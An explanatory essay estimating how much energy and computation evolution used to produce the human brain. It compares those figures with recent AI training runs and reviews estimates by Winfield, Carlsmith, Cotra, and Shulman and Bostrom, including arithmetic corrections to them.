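# How Much Energy Evolution Spent Producing the Human Brain

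## What is being estimated, and in what units

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. Producing it took hundreds of millions of years of animal life, and every animal along the way had to eat. Several researchers have tried to put a number on the energy this took, or on the amount of computation that the energy paid for. Their answers lie many orders of magnitude apart. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six of them make a factor of a million.)

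Much of the interest in this number comes from artificial intelligence. Training an AI model means running a long computation that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model does well at some task. This takes a lot of electricity, and people ask how it compares with the energy a human needs to become competent. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, count the human side over a single lifetime, and by that measure brains need orders of magnitude less energy for learning than AI systems do. But a model starts training with random parameters, whereas a newborn's brain has a layout that natural selection began shaping long before humans existed. This raises the question of whether the human side should include evolution, as Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in 2026, and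 if so, how much energy that adds.

Forecasters also use the same number to estimate how much computation an AI developer would need to reach human-level intelligence. Evolution produced that intelligence, so the computation it used might indicate the amount needed, or at least an upper limit.

### Joules and FLOP

Energy is measured in joules. A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying watts by seconds gives joules. Electricity companies prefer the watt-hour, which is one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, a megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kilowatt-hours, and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is 1,000 megawatt-hours.

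The same units work for food. Metabolic energy is the chemical energy an organism uses to live, and a person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day gets through it at about 97 watts, a fifth of which goes to the brain. (Strictly, a joule of food and a joule of electricity aren't quite like for like, since a gas turbine burns two or three joules of fuel for each joule of electricity it delivers. A factor of two or three will turn out not to matter much.)

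Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point number is a computer's way of storing a fraction or decimal, much like scientific notation, and one FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP measures a total, like the joule, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures a rate, like the watt. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent training of the most advanced language models at around 1e26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If everybody on Earth did one operation every second, they would need about 400 million years to do that many.

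A FLOP measures computation, though, not energy, and the number of FLOP you get per joule depends on the machine. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, according to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, and 50 GWh of electricity, according to a Stanford review that NDTV Profit's *AI Hidden Load* reports. That is about 1.2e11 FLOP per joule. Two years later, xAI trained Grok 4 on newer chips with roughly 24 times as much computation but only about six times as much energy. If these estimates are right, the number of FLOP per joule rose by a factor of about four in two years, but both companies are vague about what they used.

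Turning evolution's joules into FLOP, or the reverse, requires assuming a conversion rate of this sort for animals. This is harder than for chips, because animals use much of their energy for muscle, gut and body heat rather than computation, and neurons don't perform floating-point operations.

### A training run as a yardstick

Grok 4 is a convenient reference point because there are both a computation estimate for it and an energy estimate whose working anyone can check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, listed its training run in July 2026 as the largest known, at about 5e26 FLOP.

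The energy figure starts from 246 million chip-hours, where one chip-hour is an hour of work by one Nvidia H100 processor. Epoch AI multiplies this by the H100's maximum power of 700 watts, then by 2.03 for the other hardware in the building, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three quarters because chips in training don't usually run at full power. The result is 310 GWh, or 1.1e15 joules. The chip-hours are the least certain input because they rest on public statements from xAI and an assumption about how far the company scaled up from its previous model.

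Dividing computation by energy gives about 4.5e11 FLOP per joule for the whole data centre, cooling included.

A newer and larger training run produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) estimates that it took nearly 1e27 calculations, and Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101*, credits the same figure to the New York Times. Press reports also allow a rough estimate of the energy. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both put the number of processors at more than 100,000, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a run length of 90 to 120 days, a power draw of about 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72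 such processors, and an overhead factor of 1.5 for cooling and other uses. Multiplying these figures gives between 630 and 840 GWh for Astra, two to three times the Grok 4 figure. This is probably on the high side, since it assumes that every rack ran at full power for the whole period.

Grok 4 remains the better reference point because the Astra number is a guess assembled from news stories. The choice hardly matters, though, since the two numbers differ by a factor of three and estimates of the energy evolution used differ by far more.

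Both figures cover only the final training run, which produced the model people use. Ostrovsky points out that AI companies spend many times as much computation on experiments, dead ends and models they never release. A comparison that includes evolution on the human side should probably account for this computation on the AI side.

### The brain in FLOP

The brain's energy use is easy to estimate. Powell notes in *Condensed energy and channeled brute force* that the brain's power use, usually given as 20 watts, changes very little between sleep and hard thinking. Twenty years is 6.3e8 seconds, so one brain over 20 years uses 20 × 6.3e8 = 1.3e10 joules, or 3.5 MWh. As a simplification, this assumes that a baby's brain uses the same 20 watts as an adult's. Training Grok 4 used as much energy as about 90,000 brains use from birth to age 20. Counting all the energy people get from food, at 97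 watts each, the equivalent is about 18,000 people.

The amount of computation is much less certain. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and summarised the results in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software, which may be very hard to write.

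The figure of 1e15 FLOP/s is a budget on which a computer could plausibly match a brain. Nobody has counted the operations a brain performs. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge out of bricks when the only bridge you have ever seen is steel. You can estimate a number of bricks that would probably be enough to do the steel's job, but you can't learn from it the smallest number that would do, or how many bricks the steel bridge "really" contains. Carlsmith also regards the phrase "equivalent to the brain" as too unclear to use without further definition.

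The method Carlsmith trusts most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts. The brain has about 1e11 neurons, joined by 1e14 to 1e15 connections called synapses. Carlsmith assumes each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 1e13 to 1e15 signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives a range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. His separate estimate for modelling whether each neuron fires gives the same range. He suspects that learning also fits within this range, and that the brain's other signalling mechanisms, many of them slower or less precise, would not add much.

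A cruder check starts from the retina, a piece of the brain that engineers can imitate, and scales up. An old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who treated the retina as a detector of edges and motion, implies between 1e12 and 1e15 operations per second for the whole brain. Estimates based on modern neural networks that predict the retina's output imply between 1e16 and 1e20. These results span eight orders of magnitude, so the check does little to narrow the estimate, and Carlsmith treats the higher numbers only as weak evidence that his main range is too low. He puts less than a 10% chance on the brain's tasks requiring more than 1e21 FLOP/s. Overall, he finds the arguments for needing less than his range more persuasive than the arguments for needing more.

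Dividing 1e15 FLOP/s by 20 watts gives the exchange rate for brains: 5e13 FLOP per joule.

| | Energy | Computation | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain, 20 years | 1.3e10 J (3.5 MWh) | 6e23 FLOP | 5e13 |
| GPT-4 training | 1.8e14 J (50 GWh) | 2.1e25 FLOP | 1.2e11 |
| Grok 4 training | 1.1e15 J (310 GWh) | 5e26 FLOP | 4.5e11 |
| GPT-6 Astra training (rough) | 2e15 to 3e15 J (630 to 840 GWh) | nearly 1e27 FLOP | 3e11 to 4e11 |

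On these figures the brain is about a hundred times as efficient as the data centre that trained Grok 4. But that ratio carries all the uncertainty in Carlsmith's number. If 1e13 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the brain gets 5e11 FLOP per joule, about the same as the data centre. If it takes 1e17 FLOP/s, the brain is about ten thousand times as efficient.

### Three scopes

Unlike an AI training run, evolution has no defined start or end, and no meter recorded the energy it used. Anyone estimating that energy has to decide where the process begins and which organisms to count.

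Like a training procedure, natural selection changes a system in small steps and tends to keep the changes that do better by some measure. But each step of selection yields less information. A training run calculates the gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to improve the model's score, and adjusts all the parameters accordingly. Selection has no gradient, and its only feedback is sparse, roughly whether a whole animal left descendants.

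The estimates have three different scopes. The narrowest is the human line, the chain of ancestral populations that leads to people alive today. It includes the fish that were our ancestors, for example, but not their relatives on side branches.

A wider scope includes every nervous system that has ever existed. The argument for this scope is that the energy used in a search includes the energy used on unsuccessful attempts. If evolution is a search that eventually produced the human brain, then the nervous systems of insects and squid were part of that search, and their energy use counts toward the total.

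The widest scope is the whole living world. Animals can't evolve without food, and nearly all food traces back to photosynthesis, so on this view the total also includes the energy used by plants, algae and bacteria, whether or not they had any connection to a brain.

These scopes answer different questions, so no observation could show that one of them is correct. The choice among them changes the answer more than any measurement does.

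The choice of what to count can greatly change the estimate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast very capable AI by asking how much computation it had taken to "train" the human brain. As Epoch AI explains in a summary of her work, the phrase has no single obvious meaning, and Cotra ended up with six hypotheses about what to count. One counts a single brain from birth to age 32, with a median of about 1e28 FLOP after she adjusted it upwards. Another counts all the nervous systems that have ever existed, with a median of about 1e41 FLOP. These medians differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, while Carlsmith's main range for the brain itself spans four, even though very little is settled in that part of neuroscience.

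## Counting only the human line

Natural selection changes which genes are common in a population. Once two populations stop interbreeding, selection in one can no longer affect the genes of the other. The ancestors of insects split from ours roughly 570 million years ago, so no improvement in an insect brain since then has ended up in a human one. This is the best argument for the narrowest scope, since only our ancestors passed on the design of the human brain, and so only their energy went into producing it.

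The human line has to include whole populations, although the phrase, taken literally, seems to exclude every animal that died without offspring. Selection depends on some animals failing to reproduce. An animal that starved before it could breed affected the next generation by not being one of its parents, and it ate while it was alive. The count therefore has to include, for example, all the fish in the population we descend from, even the ones with no living descendants.

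### Winfield's seven stages

In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* (2014), the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield tried to estimate the energy evolution spent on the human line. He wanted to show that evolving a human-level AI would take far too much energy. He started from Richard Dawkins's *The Ancestor's Tale*, which traces human ancestry backwards through 39 ancestors that we share with other living groups. Winfield picked a few of these and divided the route from single cells to hominids into seven stages.

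For each stage he estimates how much energy an individual used per day, how old it was when it reproduced, and how many individuals were alive at once. The first two give the energy an individual used before reproducing. He multiplies this by the number of generations in the stage and by the population, then adds up the stages. (The age at reproduction makes no difference to the answer, since halving it doubles the number of generations. All that matters is energy per day, number alive and length of the stage.)

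Results are in exajoules (1 EJ = 1e18 joules). The last column was recalculated from Winfield's inputs and isn't in his paper.

| Stage | Energy per day (kJ) | Age at reproduction (years) | Duration (million years) | Number alive | Printed result (EJ) | Recalculated (EJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hominids | 8,500 | 15 | 6 | 1,000 | 186 | 18.6 |
| Primates | 4,000 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | 292 | 29.2 |
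| Mammals | 1,000 | 0.2 | 150 | 10,000 | 5,475 | 547.5 |
| Land vertebrates | 100 | 1 | 200 | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Sea vertebrates | 100 | 1 | 200 | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Multi-celled organisms | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 365 | 36.5 |
| Single-celled organisms | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 3,000 | 100 million | 109 | 11 |
| Total | | | | | about 8,000 | about 790 |

Winfield's printed results are all ten times too high. For example, one hominid using 8,500 kJ a day uses 3.1e9 J a year. A thousand of them over six million years use 3.1e9 × 1,000 × 6e6 = 1.86e19 J, which is 18.6 EJ rather than the printed 186 EJ.

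The other rows are all off by the same factor, so the cause is probably a single unit conversion error. One exajoule is 1e15 kJ, and dividing by 1e14 instead gives the printed figures. Winfield converts correctly in his own summary of the paper, Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?* (2014), where 1e14 kJ becomes 0.1 EJ. The uncorrected 8,000 EJ also appears in Elektor's *Is Energy Cost The Limiting Factor To Creating Artificial Intelligence?*.

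The corrected total is 7.9e20 J. That is about a year and a half of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate, or enough for roughly 700,000 training runs the size of Grok 4's.

The inputs are a bigger problem than the slip. Winfield can estimate energy use per day from Kleiber's law, an empirical rule for how an organism's energy use rises with its mass, but he admits he can do little more than guess at population sizes. He reasons that a very small population would have too little genetic diversity, and that a very large one makes no sense if the animals could reach only a limited number of mates. This argument is about the size of a breeding group, which may be much smaller than the number of animals alive.

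Mammals make up about 70% of the total. Winfield assumes that each one uses 1,000 kJ a day and reproduces at ten weeks. By Kleiber's law, an animal that uses that much energy weighs about 4 kg, like a cat, but reproducing at ten weeks is typical of a mouse. If our mammal ancestors were mostly small, each one used much less energy than Winfield assumes. But small animals also tend to live at higher densities, so a better estimate would lower the energy per animal and raise the number of animals.

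The single-celled row covers three billion years but contributes only about 1% of the energy. Here too, one error raises the estimate and another lowers it. The energy use per cell, about 0.1 J a day, is too high. It matches the 0.004 J an hour that Winfield gives elsewhere in the paper for a one-milligram organism, and hardly any single cell weighs that much. The number of cells, 100 million, is too low, since that is roughly the number of bacteria in half a glass of seawater.

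### Everyone who has ever lived

Adding up the energy used by everyone who has ever lived is a check on the most recent part of the human line.

The usual headcount comes from the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), whose *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the number of births since 190,000 BCE at 117 billion. PRB starts with two people and assumes steady growth between a handful of dates with rough population estimates. It then applies an assumed birth rate, which until 1 CE is 80 births a year for every 1,000 people. Other headcounts are lower, such as Westing's 1981 estimate of about 46 billion.

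Lifespans are also in dispute. PRB thinks life expectancy at birth was about 10 years for most of human history. Fabiano and Clare (2023), in *The scope of human experience*, consider this implausible because life expectancy averages over 30 in the hunter-gatherer societies that anthropologists have studied. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) raises the same objection and adds that PRB's method can't be reproduced from what PRB has published. Fabiano and Clare combine PRB's estimate of births with longer lifespans and get 3.7 trillion years of human life, or about 31 years per person. With PRB's shorter lifespans, they get 2.5 trillion, or about 21 years per person.

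The energy total depends only on how many people were alive and for how long, so births and lifespans aren't needed, just as with Winfield's generations. Adding up PRB's population figures over time, assuming steady growth between its dates, gives about 2.1 trillion years of life.

Fabiano and Clare's figure is higher partly because it combines PRB's births with longer lives. PRB uses a high birth rate because it assumes short lives, so this combination gives more people alive at once than PRB's own population figures allow. For the period from 8000 BCE to 1 CE, Fabiano and Clare's total implies an average of 150 million people alive, compared with about 72 million from PRB's populations.

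| Basis | Years of life | Brains at 20 W | Whole bodies at 97 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRB births, longer lifespans | 3.7 trillion | 2.3e21 J | 1.1e22 J |
| PRB births, PRB lifespans | 2.5 trillion | 1.6e21 J | 7.7e21 J |
| PRB populations added up over time | 2.1 trillion | 1.3e21 J | 6.4e21 J |

(The first two rows are slightly too high, since they include years that people alive today haven't lived yet. All three treat children as using as much energy as adults.)

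A large disagreement about prehistoric lifespans changes the answer by less than a factor of two. Human bodies have used roughly 1e22 J. Winfield's corrected total for the entire line back to single cells is about a tenth of that, which is less than human brains alone have used.

A part can't be bigger than the whole, and the reason for the conflict is Winfield's assumption that only 1,000 hominids were alive at any time. Over six million years, 1,000 individuals live six billion years between them. The eight billion people alive today do that in nine months. At 15 years per generation, his figures also imply that only 400 million hominids have ever lived. Weiss (1984), in *On the Number of Members of the Genus Homo*, estimated about 100 billion before farming began. (Weiss started the genus 4.5 million years ago, much earlier than PRB does, so his count includes ancestors that PRB would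 leave out of the genus *Homo*.)

The 1e22 J figure should also be treated with caution. By Fabiano and Clare's numbers, more than 90% of all human life-years came after 8000 BCE, long after the modern human brain had evolved, so most of that energy went into running brains that evolution had already produced. Selection hasn't stopped, so there is no exact date to end the count, but an estimate of what it took to produce the brain could reasonably leave out everyone since the start of farming. That leaves about 320 billion life-years, or 1e21 J for whole bodies. Even this is slightly more than Winfield's total for the whole line, so the choice of end date doesn't explain the conflict.

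### Breeding populations and numbers alive

A figure like 1,000 seems less strange beside geneticists' published estimates for ancient populations. They usually report the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised breeding population that would show the same genetic variation as the real one.

In the idealised population, two copies of the genome differ at a fraction of positions equal to 4 × N × μ, where N is the effective size and μ is the chance of a mutation at one position in one generation. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (Kim, Igawa and colleagues, 2010) uses numbers that imply that two human genomes differ at about 0.08% of positions and that μ is 2e-8. This gives N = 0.0008 / (4 × 2e-8) = 10,000. The eight billion people alive today therefore have about as much genetic variation as an idealised population of 10,000.

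In *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, Buffalo (2021) lists several reasons why the effective size of a population is usually lower than the number of individuals alive. Populations crash and then recover, but the lost variation takes a very long time to return. Some individuals have far more offspring than others. Populations split into groups that rarely mix, and selection on one gene removes variation in the genes near it.

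Northern elephant seals are an extreme case. Hunters almost wiped them out in the nineteenth century. *Genomics of post-bottleneck recovery in the northern elephant seal* puts their current effective population size at about 100 and its ratio to the actual population at 0.00045, which implies about 220,000 seals. Anyone estimating how much fish these seals eat would use the actual population.

An estimate of evolution's energy use should use the actual number of animals alive rather than the effective population size, because every animal uses energy, including the young, the old and those that never breed. Effective population size is the right measure for some genetic questions, such as how fast a population loses variation by chance.

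Even as an effective size, 1,000 is low for hominids. Kim and colleagues estimate about 100,000 for the common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees, and 10,000 to 15,000 for humans. *Mobile elements reveal small population size in the ancient ancestors* (Huff, Xing and colleagues, 2010) uses bits of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome to look further back than usual. According to The Scientist's *Ancient humans more diverse?*, the resulting estimate was about 18,500 for the period before 1.2 million years ago. More recently, *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* put the effective size of southern African populations at up to 30,000 around 200,000 years ago.

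Only one result is close to Winfield's number. In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded that our line had only about 1,280 breeding individuals between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. Even if they are right, that period is about 2% of the hominid stage, and the Natural History Museum cautions in *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that the total population was larger than 1,280.

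They may well be wrong. In *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024) simulated genomes from a population that had declined only mildly, then ran Hu and colleagues' method on them. The method showed a sharp crash that had never happened, while two other methods roughly recovered the true history. Deng and colleagues also point out that Hu and colleagues found the crash only in African populations. Africans and non-Africans shared ancestors until less than 100,000 years ago, so a real crash 900,000 years ago should show up in both.

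Converting effective population sizes into actual numbers is unavoidably rough. The elephant seal paper cites an average ratio of effective to actual size of about 0.1 for wildlife, while *Genetic Evidence of Geographical Groups among Neanderthals* assumes 0.5 for people of the last Ice Age. With a ratio of 0.1, effective sizes of 15,000 to 100,000 mean 150,000 to a million hominids alive at a time. Using these numbers in Winfield's hominid row raises its total from 1.9e19 J to between 3e21 and 2e22 J. Weiss's headcount gives a similar result, since a hundred billion individuals living 20 years each at 97 watts would have used about 6e21 J.

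The earlier stages probably need a correction too, but its size is much harder to estimate. Buffalo puts the actual number of Eurasian lynx, a thinly spread predator that is losing habitat, at around 50,000, which is already five times Winfield's figure for mammals.

The gap can be very large in the sea, where many animals release huge numbers of eggs and a few lucky parents produce most of the survivors. For such species, Buffalo gives ratios of effective to actual population size between one in a hundred and one in a million. If our fish ancestors bred this way and 10,000 was their effective size, between a million and ten billion were alive at a time. The sea-vertebrate row would then be between 7e21 and 7e25 J instead of 7e19. Genetic data can't narrow this range much, because genetic diversity varies over only three orders of magnitude across the 172 animal species in Buffalo's study,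 while estimated population sizes vary over 12.

### Brains or whole bodies

Winfield's 8,500 kJ a day is 98 watts, so he counts whole bodies. Counting only the brain would cut the human figures by a factor of five. It would cut the figures for earlier stages by more, since the brain uses a smaller share of the body's energy in most other animals, and would remove the single-celled stage entirely.

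The argument for counting only the energy used by brains is that the total energy also produced hands, livers and immune systems, so attributing all of it to the brain would overstate the brain's share.

But selection acted on whole animals, and a brain without a body to feed and carry it would have left no offspring. The energy figure for Grok 4 likewise includes cooling and other hardware in the building, which do none of the model's arithmetic but are needed to run the processors. Whole bodies are therefore the closer match for comparing energy use. For estimates of computation, the brain is the right choice because the rest of the body does little computation.

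### Predators, prey and parasites

The main objection to counting only the human line is that our ancestors didn't evolve alone. They had to escape predators, find prey and survive parasites, all of which were evolving too.

Winfield counts only the human line, so he leaves out the later evolution of reptiles, birds, lungfish and starfish, and he thinks few people would mind. He expects more argument over leaving out insects and plants, because humans and many of our ancestors depended on them for food, and flowering plants in turn depend on insects for pollination. He therefore calls his figure a lower bound and pairs it with an upper bound that includes the energy captured by all photosynthesis. He considers the share of the living world that was necessary for humans to evolve "something we cannot know".

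One reply is that some things were necessary for the human brain but don't belong in the energy count, such as sunlight and liquid water. This reply is fairly convincing for plants that mainly served as food, because the count already includes the energy our ancestors got from them.

The genetic argument for counting only the human line works less well for a predator that evolves alongside its prey. The argument establishes which animals carried the design of the brain, but not which animals helped to shape it. As prey get better at escaping, the predator gets better at hunting, and the prey's brain has to improve to keep up. When AI developers train a game-playing program against an opponent that is also learning, they pay for the electricity both programs use.

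A compromise would count other species' energy use only for the part of their lives that involved our ancestors. Predators and parasites would add little, because they could get no more energy from our ancestors than was stored in the bodies they fed on, and animals burn most of what they eat instead of storing it. Animals that our ancestors ate would add more, since an insect uses several joules of food for each joule it stores in its body. Even so, the total would probably rise by a factor of ten or less, which is small next to the uncertainty about how many ancestors there were. The total would rise much more if each species that shaped our ancestors had to be counted in full, along with whatever shaped that species in turn.

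## Counting every nervous system

Counting every animal that ever had a nervous system removes the need to decide which species shaped our ancestors, but most of those animals contributed nothing to our genes. The usual argument for including them comes from engineering. Someone trying to produce human-level intelligence by running something like evolution on a computer would want to know how much of evolution's work they would have to repeat.

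Engineers trying to build intelligence could skip much of what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, though much of evolution may have gone into developing it. The design of nervous systems is harder to skip. Counting only organisms with nervous systems leaves out nearly everything that has ever lived, since the world contains around 5e30 bacteria and similar cells but only about 1e19 insects.

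However, a developer who reran evolution from primitive worms would have to include more than the human line. Selection acted on nervous systems in every kind of animal at once, and the developer wouldn't know which branch would lead to a brain like ours. The genetic argument for counting only the human line relies on knowing in hindsight which branch succeeded.

Shulman and Bostrom mention Eric Baum's view that some of the relevant work came before the first neuron, because the way genomes are organised helps evolution search for good designs.

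The two main estimates for this scope are in FLOP because the question is about computers. They cover the computation needed to simulate the nervous systems.

### Shulman and Bostrom's range

An evolutionary algorithm makes many variants of a design, scores each one and builds the next generation from the best. Scoring usually takes the most computation. To score a brain for intelligence, you probably have to let it develop, learn and behave, which means simulating its neurons. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons rather than animals.

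Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, of which about 1e19 are alive at any time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They deliberately estimate high by assuming that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives 1e19 × 1e5 = 1e24 neurons. They then multiply by ten to account for all other animals, from copepods (tiny marine crustaceans) to birds and mammals, and reach 1e25. Human neurons were less than a ten-millionth of this total before farming, when there were fewer than 1e7 people with fewer than 1e11 neurons each.

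The next input is the cost of simulating one neuron, which depends on how much detail you want:

| Type of model | FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|
| Higher-level model of a whole system of neurons | 1 to 10 |
| Very simple model of a single neuron | 1,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million |
| Multicompartmental model, which divides each neuron into many parts | 1e9 to 1e10 |

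Finally, Shulman and Bostrom want the simulation to finish within a year. They allow for a billion years of evolution, a little longer than nervous systems have existed, so the simulation has to run a billion times faster than evolution did. That takes as much computation as simulating 1e25 × 1e9 = 1e34 neurons at normal speed.

Their printed range is 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s. The top follows from the inputs, since 1e34 neurons at 1e10 FLOP/s each need 1e44 FLOP/s. But the bottom should be 1e34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the printed figure, because the least demanding model needs 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Getting 1e31 would require 0.001 FLOP/s per neuron. Perhaps they divided by 1,000 for this model but forgot to start from 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron.

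Another remark in the paper fits 1e34 better. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 1e16 FLOP/s, and Shulman and Bostrom write that even another century of Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) wouldn't close the gap. They assume that computers gain one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, so a century would bring 15 orders of magnitude and raise the K computer's speed to 1e31 FLOP/s. That is just enough for the bottom of the printed range, but a thousand times too slow for 1e34.

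Multiplying these rates by the 3.2e7 seconds in a year gives totals of 3e41 to 3e51 FLOP for the corrected range and 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP for the printed one. The one-year deadline doesn't affect the total, because a slower computer would do the same work over a longer time.

### Cotra's worms

The other estimate is 1e41 FLOP for all nervous systems, which Cotra (2020) calls the evolution anchor in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She uses it to help estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This use assumes that AI researchers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection, and Cotra gives the anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast.

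She multiplies the time since the first neurons by the amount of computation going on at any moment. She takes the time to be 6e8 years and rounds it to 1e16 seconds. 6e8 years is actually 1.9e16 seconds, and the "~1 billion years of evolutionary history" she mentions a few lines later would be 3.2e16. These are two to three times her rounded figure, a difference too small to matter here.

For the computation, she uses nematodes, mostly microscopic worms that live in soil and on the sea floor. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at a time, and Cotra takes 1e21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and she allows each worm 1e4 FLOP/s, or a little over one FLOP/s per synapse. The calculation is then:

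1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

Cotra chose worms after comparing them with people. Today's humans perform about 7e9 × 1e15 = 7e24 FLOP/s in total, nearly as much as the worms' 1e25. But there were far fewer humans for most of our history, and practically none for most of the 6e8 years, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the two to four trillion years of human life from the previous section come to about 1e35 FLOP, a millionth of the worms' total.

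Cotra treats 1e41 as the middle of a very wide distribution, which she built in two steps. She first put ranges on the length of time, the number of animals, the computation per worm, and how well AI architectures compare with brains. She then multiplied the result by a second distribution, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards low values. This reflects her view that evolution's amount of computation would be enough to train a transformative model, and that much less might be enough. Much of the spread therefore comes from uncertainty about how much better than evolution AI developers can do, rather than about how much computation animals' nervous systems performed.

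She writes that she has "not investigated these estimates very thoroughly", and she spent the least time on this hypothesis. She suspects the figure might be too low, because it ignores the cells that came before true neurons, and because simulating the DNA of a very simple animal might take more computation than simulating its few neurons. She also thinks developers could easily improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations. She let these effects offset each other instead of estimating them, and calls this an "easy fudge".

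By Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes do as much computation in 50 seconds as xAI used to train Grok 4. Training GPT-4 took about two seconds' worth. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, an unfinished review from a 2023 mentorship programme, Ahuja and Schmidt find the anchor hard to take seriously because AI has achieved so much with far less computation.

### How many neurons there are

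Cotra's number of worms comes from Reducing Suffering's *how many wild animals are there*. Brian Tomasik calls his figures there "amateur estimates", but the one for worms has held up well. In *Nematodes uncovered*, 70 soil ecologists pooled 6,759 samples from every continent and estimated that the topsoil alone holds 4.4e20 nematodes. That is almost half of Cotra's number, without counting the worms on the sea floor.

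Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of 1e25 neurons looks too high. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* went through each major group of animals and came to between 1e23 and 1e24. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who also advised Cotra on her report, commissioned this separate count.

Much of the difference comes from the insects. The figure of 1e19 goes back to studies of soil animals, most of which are springtails and mites, not insects. Nobody has counted a springtail's neurons, but scaling down from a fruit fly by body size gives about 5,800. If 1% to 5% of the 1e19 animals have as many neurons as a fruit fly and the rest have as many as a springtail, land arthropods (insects, mites and their relatives) have between 6e22 and 2e23 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom's figure for insects was 1e24.

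Nematodes have only 302 neurons each, if *C. elegans* is typical, but there are so many of them that they have at least 1e23 neurons altogether. Fish have between 4e22 and 1.4e23. All other groups are much smaller, including humans with 6e20. (The post isn't consistent about nematodes, and one passage gives a total as high as 3e24, which would still be below Shulman and Bostrom's.)

Eukaryote Writes Blog adds up the neuron-years in all of evolution, where one neuron-year is one neuron alive for one year. If the number of neurons reached its present level when insects evolved, about 470 million years ago, the total is 1e32 neuron-years. If the number of neurons instead rose and fell with the estimated mass of plants and animals, the total is 7e32. Shulman and Bostrom's inputs imply 1e34. Cotra doesn't count neurons, but 1e21 worms with 302 neurons each over 1e16 seconds also come to 1e32.

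The estimates of neuron-years agree only if they count all animals. Cotra calls the worms "our ancestors", which is misleading because the great majority of them had no human descendants. The previous section's highest estimate for our fish ancestors was ten billion alive at a time. If each had 5 million neurons, like a zebrafish, they had 5e16 neurons in total. Cotra's worms had about six million times as many. Her 1e41 FLOP is therefore a reasonable attempt to estimate the computation done by all animals, but it would be much too high for our ancestors alone.

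### FLOP per neuron

| Input | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Typical animal | Fruit fly | Nematode |
| Number alive | 1e19, then a tenfold increase for other animals | 1e21 |
| Neurons per animal | 1e5 | 302 (she works from 7,500 synapses) |
| Neurons alive | 1e25 | 3e23 |
| Time | 3.2e16 seconds | 1e16 seconds |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1 to 1e10 | About 33 |
| Total | 3e41 to 3e51 FLOP | 1e41 FLOP |

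Shulman and Bostrom use single values for the number of neurons and the time, so all ten orders of magnitude in their corrected range come from the FLOP assumed per neuron. The printed range spans thirteen orders of magnitude, but the other three seem to come from the slip at the low end. With Cotra's 33 FLOP/s per neuron, their estimate becomes 1e43, a hundred times hers. A factor of about 30 comes from their larger number of neurons, and the remaining factor of three from their longer time.

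Estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain provide a rough check on the FLOP/s needed per neuron. For a brain with 1e11 neurons, Shulman and Bostrom's least demanding neuron model would require 1e11 FLOP/s and their most detailed one 1e21. Carlsmith's main range for the brain is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, or 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron, and he thinks it unlikely that the brain's tasks need more than 1e21 FLOP/s. The top few orders of magnitude in Shulman and Bostrom's range are therefore probably too high.

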